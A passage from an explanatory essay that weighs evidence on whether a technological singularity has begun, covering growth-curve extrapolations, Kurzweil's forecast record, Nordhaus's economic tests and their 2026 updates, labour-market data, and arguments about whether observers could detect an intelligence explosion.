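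Their plain population curve has not been accurate either. It gives about 8.2 billion people for 2014, which is 12% too many, and about 12 billion for 2026, nearly 50% more than there are. Moving the date fifty years later only postponed the error. Nothing in the paper requires machines to think, and Vinge, who listed it among the references for a 2011 talk, noted that it predicted strangeness "from a different direction" than the technological singularity.

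Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used a more careful method. He modelled the value of everything the world produces, using estimates going back thousands of years, and let chance push growth up or down at each step, which gives a range of possible futures instead of one curve. In the model's projections from 2019 output, an explosion is practically certain, with a median year of 2047.

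Roodman himself called that implausible, though he did not think it discredited the approach. His median forecast of growth for 2020 was already about 7%, roughly twice the usual rate of recent decades. When he let natural resources run down as output grew, the infinities disappeared, and an explosion could turn into a collapse. He concluded that the long-run tendency is towards instability rather than the steady growth of the last century, which is a much weaker but more believable claim than a predicted date.

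These dates differ so much because the data end decades before the singular point. Far from that point, curves with quite different end dates have almost the same shape, so small errors in old estimates or a slightly different exponent move the date a long way. Every such formula also assumes that whatever drove the acceleration will continue. For most of history, more people meant more inventions, which meant more food and so more people. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes the end of this feedback loop to the demographic transition, in which richer families began to have fewer children instead of more. A curve fitted to earlier data could not have predicted this. AI might restore the loop if machines can do the work of inventors, since people can build machines much faster than they can raise children. We would need evidence about AI, rather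 than medieval population figures, to judge whether machines can do that work.

### Do the curves bend?

The physicist Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to a list of 28 milestones in the history of the universe and humanity, and concluded in 2002 that the pace of change had peaked around 1990. Kurzweil used Modis's list in his 2005 book as evidence of acceleration. The same milestones could support both arguments because the first half of an S-curve looks much like an exponential. The list is also weak evidence for either argument, since people choosing milestones tend to remember more from recent centuries than from earlier ones.

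Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, denied that there was any acceleration to extrapolate. A philosopher born in 1956, he compared his own life with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and most vaccines arrive, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80%. He had seen mainly the growth of computing. He also thought that charts of rising productivity since 1750 reflected the spread of capitalism more than faster invention. His comparison is as selective as Davison's list of gadgets, and it ended in 2008, but it shows that doubling the power of chips does not necessarily double their effect on people's lives.

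Nordmann was more convincing when he attacked forecasts that extended Moore's law to other fields. His example was the brain-computer link, whose speed rose from 2 bits per minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006. Enthusiasts concluded that it would match speech by 2020. That date didn't even fit their own trend, since a twentyfold gain every four years would have reached the speed of speech in about 2012. The faster of two speech implants reported in 2023 decoded 78 words per minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. The two early figures came from different stages of a young technology, and nobody should have fitted a curve to them. Nordmann was also right that Moore's law held partly because the industry adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to meet it, while brain implants had no such plan.

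In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) counted well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and fitted three overlapping S-curves, one for each wave of AI research. The curve for the third wave, deep learning, rises fastest at 2024.46, and a separate count of AI papers gives 2024.88. They expect this wave to fade between 2035 and 2040 unless researchers make a fundamental advance, and they conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

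The fit does not support such a firm conclusion. Every S-curve has a point of fastest growth, so the method was bound to find one, and the data stop before it. The position of that point depends on the final height of the curve, which is hard to estimate from the first half. Their own results show this difficulty. The full count gives a ceiling of about 1,665 systems for the third wave, but separate fits for universities, companies and joint projects give ceilings that add up to only about 1,190, and all three peak before 2024. Some systems may belong to none of these groups, but probably not the hundreds needed to explain the gap.

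They also tried a formula of the kind Sornette uses, which has a singular date built in. It scored 168.88 on a standard measure that weighs accuracy against complexity, where lower is better, and the three S-curves scored 168.55. That gap is too small to justify preferring either, so the data fit a coming peak and a coming explosion about equally well.

The three-wave curve implies that by late 2026 new systems should be appearing at about 92% of the peak rate, a fall too small to notice in annual counts. Evidence about ability is stronger, but Jin and colleagues did not measure ability. They counted a minor system and GPT-4 as one each, so their total could level off while the best models improved faster than ever. The evidence from 2026 suggests roughly this pattern. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, and AI began to settle famous mathematical problems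 that were beyond any system in 2024. METR's estimate covers only one company, so it doesn't prove that the whole field has sped up, but it makes 2024 an unlikely peak for AI's abilities.

Jin and colleagues could reply that the advances of 2026 belong to a fourth wave. Similarly, whenever a curve flattens, Kurzweil can say that a new method may be about to take over. Both theories can be made to fit almost any result unless their authors say beforehand what would count as a new wave or a new method.

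### How Kurzweil's forecasts have scored

Kurzweil also made forecasts with dates, which are easier to check. By his own count, his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained 147 predictions for 2009. In 2010 he judged 115 of them entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, meaning they would come true within a year or two, for a combined 86%. He called 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. In *Singularity Indicators*, Davison thought this evaluation reasonable on the whole and noted that some of the successes, such as electronic books, had seemed unlikely only five years earlier.

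Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organized an independent check of the predictions for 2009. Volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false and judged only about half to be true or mostly true. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019, and volunteers rated more than half as plainly false.

Part of the gap for 2009 arises because Kurzweil gave credit for things that arrived a little late, which is fair when testing his picture of the future but not when testing his dates. The wording also left room for judgement. A technology may exist in a laboratory, in a few shops or in most homes, and an author knows which of these he meant, but the volunteers had only the text. Neither percentage measures skill by itself, because some of the predictions were fairly safe in 1999 and many depended on the same trend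 towards smaller, better-connected computers. Judging skill would require a comparison with other forecasters' answers to the same questions, which nobody collected at the time.

The drop in accuracy between Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and those for 2019 is more revealing than the argument over the 86% figure. Twenty-year forecasts are harder than ten-year ones, but the later set also relied more on fields outside computing and on increases in computing power that didn't happen. Kurzweil expected that by 2019 computers would be largely invisible, with images projected straight into the eye, and that life expectancy would be over 100, when in the United States it was about 79. Even a correct forecast can mean little. He predicted that by 2019 there would be frequent reports of computers passing the Turing test, though not rigorously, and the publicity about Eugene Goostman in 2014 fits that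 very well.

Kurzweil's predictions about AI were better. In his 2001 essay, he expected computers to read on their own, and to understand and model what they read, by the second decade of the century. He imagined them later reading all the world's literature. In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, which was trained on a large part of the public web. Few people in 2001 would have predicted such an early date. But Kurzweil had tied this progress to cheap hardware and to copying the design of the brain, and neither arrived on schedule. Developers made up for the missing computing power by spending millions of dollars on a model, while he had assumed a machine costing about a thousand dollars.

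## Did the economy show it?

The US economy of 2014 showed no singularity. Productivity was growing slowly, with no sign of speeding up. Two trends did fit an economic singularity, but they were so gradual that they pointed to one in 2100 or later. By late 2026 both trends had continued, but productivity was growing at about its long-run average and unemployment was lower than in 2014.

Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, designed the most direct test in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He asked whether information technology was about to push economic growth above 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity. Several spreadsheets in his *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* date from June 2014, so he was working on the question within weeks of the warning by Hawking and his co-authors.

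### Why cheap computing need not speed up growth

Nordhaus estimated that the cost of a standard computation had fallen by about half every year since 1940, yet overall economic growth had not sped up. His explanation is that people need food as well as information, and factories also need workers, energy and materials. The effect of cheaper computing on growth therefore depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one good or input replaces another.

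On the demand side, suppose computing becomes 10% cheaper each year relative to everything else. If the elasticity is 1.25, people buy about 12.5% more of it relative to other goods, so spending on computing rises by about 2.5% a year relative to other spending. If the elasticity is 0.75, they buy only 7.5% more, and relative spending falls by about 2.5%. Economic growth is an average of each industry's growth, weighted by spending, so computing can raise it only if computing's share of spending increases, which requires an elasticity above one. With an elasticity below one, computing could become a negligible share of spending even if computers kept improving forever.

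The economist William Baumol had described the gloomy version of this process, in which spending shifts towards services such as live music, whose productivity hardly improves. Nordhaus called the opposite case, in which spending shifts towards products whose productivity rises quickly, "Baumol's cost euphoria". In 2015 he counted it as a possible route to a singularity, but the growth it can produce is limited. If people spent all their money on a product whose productivity rose by 10% a year, the economy would grow by 10% a year and no faster. In a revision of the paper, Nordhaus (2017) accepted that only the production side can make growth accelerate without limit.

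There, businesses combine labour with information capital, meaning computers, software and the machines they run. If α is the share of income that goes to capital, output grows at the rate

*g*(*Y*) = α[*g*(*A*) + *g*(*K*)] + (1 − α)*n*,

where *g*(*A*) is the yearly improvement in each machine, *g*(*K*) is the growth in the number of machines, and *n* is the growth of the workforce. With an elasticity below one, α shrinks towards zero, because businesses can't make much use of ever better machines without more workers. Output then grows no faster than the workforce. At exactly one, α is constant and growth settles at a steady rate. Above one, α rises towards 100%, and the economy becomes a system in which machines make more machines. Since part of the output goes into building new machines, and each of these is better than the last, growth keeps accelerating.

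### An explosion after 70 years

Nordhaus simulated this with a constant workforce, machines that improve by 10% a year, and an elasticity of 1.25. The simulated economy looks fairly ordinary for decades. Growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%, and after about 70 years growth exceeds the range of his chart.

The long delay follows from the formula he used. The ratio of capital's share to labour's share rises with the fifth root of effective capital per worker, which is the number of machines multiplied by their quality. For capital's share to go from 40% to 80% of income, that ratio has to rise sixfold, from 2/3 to 4. Effective capital per worker must then grow by a factor of 6⁵, or 7,776. If machines improve by 10% a year and their number grows by 3%, that takes about 70 years.

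The date is extremely sensitive to the elasticity. In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus's simplest estimate of the elasticity for the United States from 1948 to 2014 was 1.08. At that value, effective capital per worker would have to grow about 32 billion-fold to produce the same rise in capital's share.

Late in Nordhaus's simulation, the growth rate itself doubles about every seven years. This is the double exponential growth that Kurzweil described, so even though growth is explosive, output never becomes infinite. The simulation assumes that all capital improves as fast as computers do, but most real capital is buildings and ordinary equipment.

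In the model, everybody still has a job. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, but wages always grow four-fifths as fast as output, so they explode too. Nordhaus compared them to crumbs from an enormous and fast-growing cake.

### Seven tests on US data

Nordhaus derived six signs of a singularity from the production side and one from the demand side, and checked them against official US statistics.

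| Sign | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demand: spending shifts towards goods whose productivity grows fast | It shifted slightly the other way, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year | Negative |
| 1. Productivity growth rises | Total factor productivity grew by 1.3% a year on average from 1949 to 2014, with a slight downward trend | Negative |
| 2. Capital's share of income rises | Up about 0.2 points a year since 1990 and nearly 0.5 since 2000 | Positive; 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years |
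| 3. Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | They fell by 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in the 1990s and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| 4. Capital grows ever faster than output | The ratio of capital to output fell in all three periods | Negative |
| 5. Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | From 4.6% in 1960 to 9.1% in 1990 and 10.1% in 2012 | Positive; more than 100 years away |
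| 6. Wage growth rises | Real pay per hour grew by 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, 2.0% in the 1990s and 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that more labour and capital can't explain. It is the most direct measure here because the claim predicts faster growth. A rise could have had many causes, but the lack of a rise is hard to reconcile with a singularity already under way.

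The rise in capital's share is the best economic evidence that a singularity was approaching. Nordhaus did not know what had caused it, and other economists suspected that much of it came from housing or from the way statisticians count the income of the self-employed. He got his date of 2100 by extending the rise in a straight line. In his own model the share climbs faster as growth picks up, so if the model is right, the date should probably be earlier.

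Information capital grew as a share of total capital mainly because companies owned more software and other intellectual property. Computers and their accessories fell from 0.7% of all capital in 1990 to 0.5% in 2012, even though businesses were buying far more computing power. Prices fell faster than purchases rose, as expected with an elasticity below one. At the average pace since 1960, information capital as a whole would take nearly 140 years to reach 80% of the total.

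The capital–output test is weaker than it looks. In the last stage of Nordhaus's model, each machine produces more every year, so the ratio of machines to output falls. If statisticians adjust for the machines' quality, as they do for the US figures, the ratio rises at first and then levels off. A flat ratio could therefore occur whether or not the economy is approaching a singularity.

The seven results are not independent either. When wages follow productivity, slow productivity growth makes both tests negative. The count of five negatives to two positives therefore matters less than the productivity figures and the slow pace of the two positive trends.

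Nordhaus also looked at warfare, where armies have strong reasons to replace people with machines. Pay had risen slightly as a share of US defence output over two decades, despite the arrival of drones and bomb-disposal robots.

### What changed by 2021

Nordhaus dropped the tests of wages and capital prices from the 2017 revision and added two others. One was whether the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is above one, and the result was ambiguous. His simplest estimates were 0.93 for 1948–1965 and 1.19 for 1965–2014. When he allowed for a steady bias in technology towards one input, the estimate for the whole period fell to 0.66. The other was for hidden productivity growth. If statisticians had badly underestimated the improvement in computers, industries that use computers should have seemed to produce more and more from the same inputs. He found no such acceleration.

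The published version (Nordhaus 2021) kept the same six tests and reached the same conclusion as in 2015. Two tests were weakly positive, the other four were negative or ambiguous, and the trends put a singularity about a century away.

### The dispute between Gordon and Brynjolfsson

Economists were already arguing about the same figures, which showed slow productivity growth. In January 2014, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, then both at MIT, published *The Second Machine Age*. They retold the story of the inventor of chess, who asks for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and twice as many on each square after that. The quantities become absurd only in the second half of the board. Counting doublings of computer power from 1958, they calculated that the United States entered the second half in 2006, and they expected self-driving cars and talking computers to be only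 the beginning. They argued that productivity was growing slowly because companies needed time to reorganize around new machines.

The midpoint of the chessboard, which *The Second Machine Age* (2014) uses to mark when computing's repeated doublings become large, is as arbitrary as the "knee" of an exponential curve. The book's better argument is that the gains from a new technology can take decades to appear. American factories began to install electric motors in the 1880s, but the large gains came in the 1920s, after engineers had redesigned buildings and production lines around the motors.

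Robert Gordon of Northwestern University replied that the effect of computers had already come. Productivity grew faster between about 1996 and 2004, as offices adopted the personal computer and the internet, and then its growth slowed again. He thought that electricity, running water and the internal combustion engine had changed life far more, and that people could make such changes only once. In a February 2014 paper, he forecast that US output per person would grow by only 0.9% a year for the 25 to 40 years after 2007, compared with 2.0% from 1891 to 2007.

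So far the result is between the two, but closer to Gordon. Output per person grew by about 1.2% a year from 2007 to 2024. The two economists later made a public bet on whether US labour productivity would grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from early 2020 to the end of 2029. By 2025 the average was about 2%, which put Brynjolfsson ahead but was still slightly below the average of about 2.1% since 1947. Brynjolfsson, the optimist, could therefore win the bet with roughly normal growth, without anything like a singularity.

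### More researchers for the same growth

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb offered a reason why rapid progress in chips had not sped up economic growth. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they compared the growth of various technologies with the research effort behind each. Keeping up Moore's law had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, research effort had to double every 13 years to keep output per person growing at a constant rate.

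This is the best measurement of something like Allen's complexity brake. It means that progress can follow a smooth exponential curve while the effort needed to sustain it grows rapidly, and that technology does not automatically speed up its own progress. The researchers estimated effort from spending, some of which goes on copying competitors or on features that customers hardly notice, so the exact rate is uncertain. But they found the same pattern in crops, medicine and individual companies.

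A single doubling of the world's research effort would offset about 13 years of decline in research productivity, after which growth would be back where it started. For a lasting acceleration, research effort would have to keep doubling faster than ideas get harder to find. The number of human researchers can't double that fast for long, but the number of machine researchers might. Davidson used the same history to argue that stagnation is highly plausible if people keep doing the research, and that explosive growth is plausible if advanced AI takes over.

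### Kurzweil's growth forecasts

Kurzweil had expected the acceleration much earlier. In 2001 he wrote that the US economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year, the limit that policymakers then assumed. He also expected the long-term growth rate to keep rising and recessions to be shallow and short. According to *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), an analysis by the American think tank FAI, growth exceeded 3.5% in only two years between 2002 and 2024. These were 2004, during the housing boom, and 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. The recession that began in late 2007 was the deepest since the 1930s.

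In a 2005 post on Econlib, the economist Arnold Kling proposed testing Kurzweil's ideas against output per person in 2025. If it was more than five times its 2005 level, he wrote, growth would have made worries about public debt trivial. That required growth of 8.4% a year. FAI compares $44,000 in 2005 with about $70,000 today, a rise of 59%, but the first figure appears to be in 2005 prices and the second in 2017 prices. In constant prices, the rise was a little under 30%.

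In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil accepted that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s but argued that the figures leave out free digital products. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful than the $3.1 million computer he used as a student, yet it adds only a few hundred dollars to measured output. He also valued the time Americans spent on social media at more than $1 trillion a year, while the companies earned about $36 billion from advertising.

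The statistics miss some of the gains from information technology. Nordhaus thought these were too small to matter, but errors in two of his calculations understate them. He estimated that consumers' purchases of information technology were about 2.5% of the economy, and supposed that statisticians underestimated productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year. He put the effect on total productivity growth at 0.025 points a year, but 10% of 2.5% is 0.25 points. He also valued people's free personal use of the internet at $135 billion in 2015. His stated assumptions (half an hour a day for 245 million adults, worth $9 an hour more than what they would otherwise have done) give about $400 billion, which would add about 0.1 points a year to growth since 1995.

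Even the corrected figures do not come close to showing explosive growth. The economist Chad Syverson calculated in 2017 that the productivity slowdown after 2004 had cost the United States nearly $3 trillion in yearly output by 2015. Kurzweil's trillion dollars, which counts every hour on social media as paid work, would cover about a third of that. Earlier statistics also missed a great deal. Nordhaus mentioned antibiotics, anaesthetics and indoor plumbing, all worth much more to people than they paid. To show an acceleration, Kurzweil would need evidence that the unmeasured part is growing faster than it used to.

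### Would the tests give a warning?

If new technology takes decades to affect output, productivity figures from 2014 are weak evidence about that year's inventions. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the statistics did improve about eight years later. Nordhaus replied in 2017 that a singularity would differ from steam or electricity, which made workers more productive. Cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the need for pilots. This explains well why the eventual effect might be larger, but it doesn't show that the effect would come sooner, so the delay still limits what his tests can predict.

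Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, took the results as evidence against Nordhaus's model, but not against every kind of singularity. In *Failed Singularity Model*, he wrote that the data rejected most of the model's predictions and that the best estimates put the elasticity below one, so the case was even weaker than Nordhaus had allowed. He asked for another simple model that fit the data better.

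Hanson had written one himself in 2001. In it, machines at first do only some jobs and make human workers more valuable, and the economy grows by about 4% a year. Once machines are cheap enough to replace workers in general, growth rises to about 40%. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe a similar threshold. Suppose a robot can do any job but costs more than a worker. Nobody builds one, and labour and capital behave like the poor substitutes they are today. Wages eventually rise enough to make the robot worth building, and capital can then replace labour completely. They therefore expect a period of rapid growth at some point, "whether or not economic data suggest that it is imminent".

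With such a threshold, Nordhaus's extrapolations to 2100 have little value, because they assume that past elasticity will continue. A participant in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly thought that Nordhaus relied on a short run of data and on strong assumptions about how technology would change. But the participant also thought that slow productivity growth counted against a singularity soon, since periods of both acceleration and stagnation tend to persist.

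The tests are much better at showing whether a singularity is under way than at showing how far off it is. The national accounts would clearly show growth above 20% a year within a year or two, and the economy of 2014 was growing far more slowly than that.

### The same signs in 2026

Brynjolfsson now directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates Nordhaus's tests every month. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows twelve indicators, and the edition of 1 July 2026 found "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

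| Strength of evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth of electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output; total factor productivity; labour productivity; energy use; two measures of how far capital has replaced labour along entire supply chains |

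The lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share and information capital's share. It dropped the capital–output ratio, which might move in either direction, and elasticity and unmeasured productivity, because nobody publishes regular, reliable figures for them. It added interest rates, which should rise if people expect to be much richer soon and so have less reason to save. Nordhaus had written that interest rates would fall to zero as a singularity approached, but the return on capital rises in his own model, so the lab's test is better.

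The researchers call the evidence "strong" when an indicator's latest value is at or above the 95th percentile of their simulations. They model how the indicator behaved up to 2019, then simulate what it might have done since if it had stayed around its 2010 level. A share that has climbed steadily since 2010 can therefore count as strong evidence without having accelerated. This apparently happened with both strong indicators, which the lab's notes describe as continuing their historical upward trends. The two indicators correspond to the two tests that were already positive in Nordhaus's data.

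Still, only two or three of twelve unrelated indicators would be expected to reach the mild level or above by chance, and six did. But several of them measure nearly the same thing, and companies were spending enormous sums on data centres, which directly raised the amount of computing equipment and the demand for electricity. The indicators show that businesses were investing heavily in AI, while the neutral ones show that this had not yet made the economy unusually productive. The verdicts were the same in an earlier version of the tracker, from June 2026, except that interest rates were neutral.

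Later figures fit the same description. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year before. Growth was clearly faster than in the early 2010s, when it was less than 1% a year, but it equalled the post-war average and was at the low end of the range for the previous two years.

Total output had not taken off either. In July the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that output was still growing at around its historical average. Musk, quoted by FAI in January 2026, had forecast double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months. FAI fitted a simple statistical model to recent growth and found that a quarter of 5% growth would be within the normal range, but a quarter of 10% growth would be strong evidence of a change.

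Labour's share of income has moved further. International Business Times reported in December 2026 that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, which put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The share was about 52% in 2014, so it has fallen by an average of only about 0.2 percentage points a year. Nordhaus's model predicts a fall, but at this rate capital and other non-labour income would take well over a century to reach 80% of the total. This measure also counts the wear and ageing of equipment as income that does not go to workers. Computers lose their value quickly, so a boom in data centres lowers labour's share even if nobody loses a job.

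### Have machines displaced workers?

Vinge expected lasting technological unemployment as the singularity approached, and in 2014 some people thought it had started. US employment had recovered very slowly from the recession, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee pointed out that productivity had grown faster than employment since about 2000. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford classed 47% of US jobs as at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. However, they estimated what machines could do, not how many jobs would disappear.

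The weak job market of 2014 turned out to be mostly the result of a slow recovery. Unemployment averaged 6.2% that year and had fallen to about 3.5% by the end of 2019. In November 2026 it was 4.0%, according to HRD America's report on that month's jobs figures, although hiring had stalled and the number of jobs had fallen by 6,000. Unemployment figures leave out people who have given up looking for work, but there was no large displacement of workers among them. The share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job rose from about 77% in 2014 to more than 80% in 2025.

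The effect may be starting with younger workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab used payroll records to compare employment trends across occupations according to how much of their work AI can do. It reported in June 2026 that the trends since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 differed only modestly overall, but that among workers aged 22 to 25, the occupations most exposed to AI had clearly diverged from the least exposed. Employment trends were related to the use of AI to automate tasks, but not to its use to assist workers. This would be expected if AI were replacing beginners, but the correlation could have other causes, such as technology companies cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic. Workers aged 22 to 25 also made up only 7.4% of employment in the sample.

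Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a typical month. The true number of jobs lost to AI could be lower, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or higher, because they may replace people by not hiring. Goldman also estimated that construction linked to data centres had 319,000 more jobs than its earlier trend implied.

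Vinge's sign had therefore not appeared by late 2026, and its absence counts against his account more than against Nordhaus's. In Nordhaus's basic model, machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, so everyone stays employed at rapidly rising wages while labour's share of income falls. Mass unemployment appears only in a variation where machines can do everything that unskilled workers do, and welfare payments or other support set a floor under wages. Once machines cost less than that floor, employers stop hiring unskilled people. An economic singularity could therefore arrive with nearly everyone in work, but productivity would have to grow faster than 2% a year.

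## Could people living through a singularity tell that it had begun?

People could easily miss the start of a gradual singularity but could hardly miss its later stages. A search in 2014 that found nothing was therefore good evidence against a singularity already well under way, and weaker evidence against one that had only just started. In 2025 and 2026, several heads of technology companies declared that the singularity had begun. They and their critics disagreed mostly about what "singularity" means and about the future, and much less about what AI could already do.

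### How a start could go unnoticed

Brooks gave the simplest reason people might not be able to tell, which is that the change would be gradual, with no first day to notice. IEET's *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* reports that he proposed in the title of his keynote to treat the singularity as "a period, not an event". A year later, in Zorpette and Horgan's report, he wrote that ordinary economic and social forces would make machines more intelligent with each generation, while people changed along with them. He even wondered whether some kind of AGI already existed on Google's servers without anyone knowing. Vinge thought such doubts were most likely if the singularity came about through the internet.

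In his 2010 notes, Vinge also mentioned that many enthusiasts expected people who were themselves becoming smarter to find the singularity as easy to navigate as past technological revolutions. One contributor to *comments on Vinge's Singularity* instead imagined a small group moving beyond everyone else's view, with most of humanity barely aware of it.

Kelly's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, in The Technium, makes the most general argument. Kelly thought that people can see a change from one level of organization to the next only after they have reached the new level. He wrote that the growth of a brain from a few cells to an alert mind would look to a single neuron like a slow gathering of more neurons. He also imagined a caveman whose friends suspect he has been drinking when he announces that they are talking, with words. Kelly expected life to seem ordinary for the next hundred years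 while something new took shape.

The caveman is a poor guide to a change that takes a few decades in a society that measures nearly everything, because the change in his time was spread over many generations of people who kept no records. The neuron is a worse example, since it perceives nothing. Kelly accepted that things would speed up, and people can measure a speed-up even if daily life feels normal.

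### Hutter's insiders and outsiders

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, then at the Australian National University, worked out what different observers of a singularity would see. He imagined a society of software minds living in a simulated world on ever faster computers.

He started from an argument Yudkowsky made in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research. Once machines as capable as people do the research, and run on the computers they improve, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, at which point the speed would be infinite.

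People living inside a simulation might not notice that a singularity had begun. If their minds and surroundings sped up together, life would feel the same as before. They could detect the change only by observing the real world, where everything would appear to slow down and finally stop. If the extra computing power were used to create more minds instead, no individual mind would become faster.

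At first the outsiders, who are ordinary people, could record the simulated society and replay it in slow motion, although they would fall further behind. Eventually their recorders would be too slow. By then the signals might look like random noise, because the minds would have good reasons to compress their information, and perfectly compressed information looks random to anyone who can't decode it. Hutter doubted that outsiders would still connect what they saw with intelligence. He concluded that an intelligence explosion might happen without anyone perceiving it as one.

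This conclusion is about the height of the explosion, though, not its beginning. Before the signals turned to noise, outsiders would see thought getting faster and factories converting matter into computers on a massive scale. If the computers spread outwards, people would have to flee. People might not recognize this as intelligence, but they would certainly notice it, and nobody in 2014 saw anything like it.

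Hutter also wrote that a singularity might already be unavoidable, just as a spaceship near a black hole may be doomed because its engines are too weak, even though escape is possible in principle. If "begun" means only that nobody will be able to stop it, then visiting a laboratory can't show whether it has begun, because that depends on what people decide later.

### A change that nobody could miss

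Vinge expected most forms of the singularity to be obvious. In an interview quoted in the Kurzweil Library's *When the Singularity happens, it will be ‘very obvious’* (2011), he said the event would be so spectacular that nobody would question it. The signs he suggested were real-world events that no human can explain, or people who say the singularity has happened and "can demonstrably outperform you in everything you do".

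Vinge was thinking partly of a hard takeoff. In a passage from his 2008 essay that Gizmodo reprinted, a research team's experiment finally works and transforms the world within hours. He thought this possible because malicious software already spread very fast, as the Slammer worm did across the internet in 2003. He also pointed out that early humans could change their surroundings far faster than other animals. In his 1993 essay, which Live Science quotes, he wrote that the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers involved.

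These views are compatible with Brooks's because they concern different stages. A hard takeoff comes without warning but is obvious once it happens. A gradual one gives many ambiguous signs and may never have a clear starting date, but if it continues, machines eventually outperform people at everything, and people would notice.

### What was it worth to find nothing in 2014?

Suppose someone in 2014 gave a 5% chance that a singularity had begun, then searched and found no sign of it. If the start of a singularity would leave visible signs nine times out of ten, the chance falls to about 0.5%. If it would leave them only half the time, the chance falls to 2.6%, and if it would never leave any, the chance stays at 5%. The arguments of Brooks, Kelly and Hutter can therefore justify ignoring a negative finding, but not treating it as evidence that a singularity has begun.

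Whether people could tell that a singularity had begun depends on what kind it was. An economic singularity would have shown up in the national accounts, and a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual field would have been hard to hide for long. A superhuman network would have been harder to recognize because nobody had agreed what to look for. The early rounds of an intelligence explosion could also have gone unseen inside a company. In 2014, however, the leading groups published most of their best work, including DeepMind's Atari program. None of the published systems was improving its own ability to improve.

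The finding is more secure now that years have passed. Both Kelly and Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex whom Live Science interviewed in August 2026, thought that people could identify such a change in hindsight. By Yudkowsky's arithmetic, a runaway that started in 2014 would have ended by 2018. A slower one could have lasted longer, but people were still directing AI research at the end of 2026.

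The search said much less about the years to come, because a hard takeoff might give no warning.

### Signs that always count in favour

The opposite mistake is to count every impressive device as evidence of a singularity while ignoring disappointments. Vinge joked in the same interview that if 2070 arrives without a singularity, there will still be believers who say "It happened and you never noticed it!" The Kurzweil Library's writer then joked that perhaps a secret hard takeoff had already happened, and the whole singularity movement was a conspiracy to cover it up. Anyone who believed this could take a lack of evidence as a sign that the cover-up was working.

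Serious attempts at measurement can have the same fault. In *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) offered what they called the first objective metric. They listed nine abilities, such as problem-solving, learning and creativity, and gave each a starting probability of 50%. They used Bayes' rule to raise these probabilities to account for seven milestones, including Deep Blue's win at chess and Watson's at *Jeopardy!*. The average came to 83%, which they took as the probability that someone will achieve AGI.

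Bayes' rule is sound, but using it requires an estimate of how likely each milestone would have been if AGI were never coming. The published figures fit a simple shortcut in which a milestone with an 85% chance if AGI is coming has a 15% chance if it isn't. Deep Blue's victory alone therefore raises the probability for problem-solving from 50% to 85%. But Deep Blue could only play chess, and engineers could have built it just as easily in a world where AGI was impossible.

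Failures also can't lower the score, because an ability for which there is no evidence stays at 50%. Since the score starts at 50% and can only rise, it would have supported an optimist in any year. Applying the same numbers to earlier dates gives 64% for 1997, after two milestones, and 77% for the end of 2014, after four.

Hutter preferred a more principled measure, universal intelligence. It averages an agent's performance over all the problems it might face, giving simpler ones more weight, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody can calculate it exactly, and it doesn't settle what would count as an explosion, because the size of an improvement depends on the scale. When a program improves from 0.9 to 0.99, its score rises by 10%. If the score *I* is converted to 1/(1 − *I*), the same improvement becomes a tenfold rise, from 10 to 100. Hutter thought the original scale more plausible.

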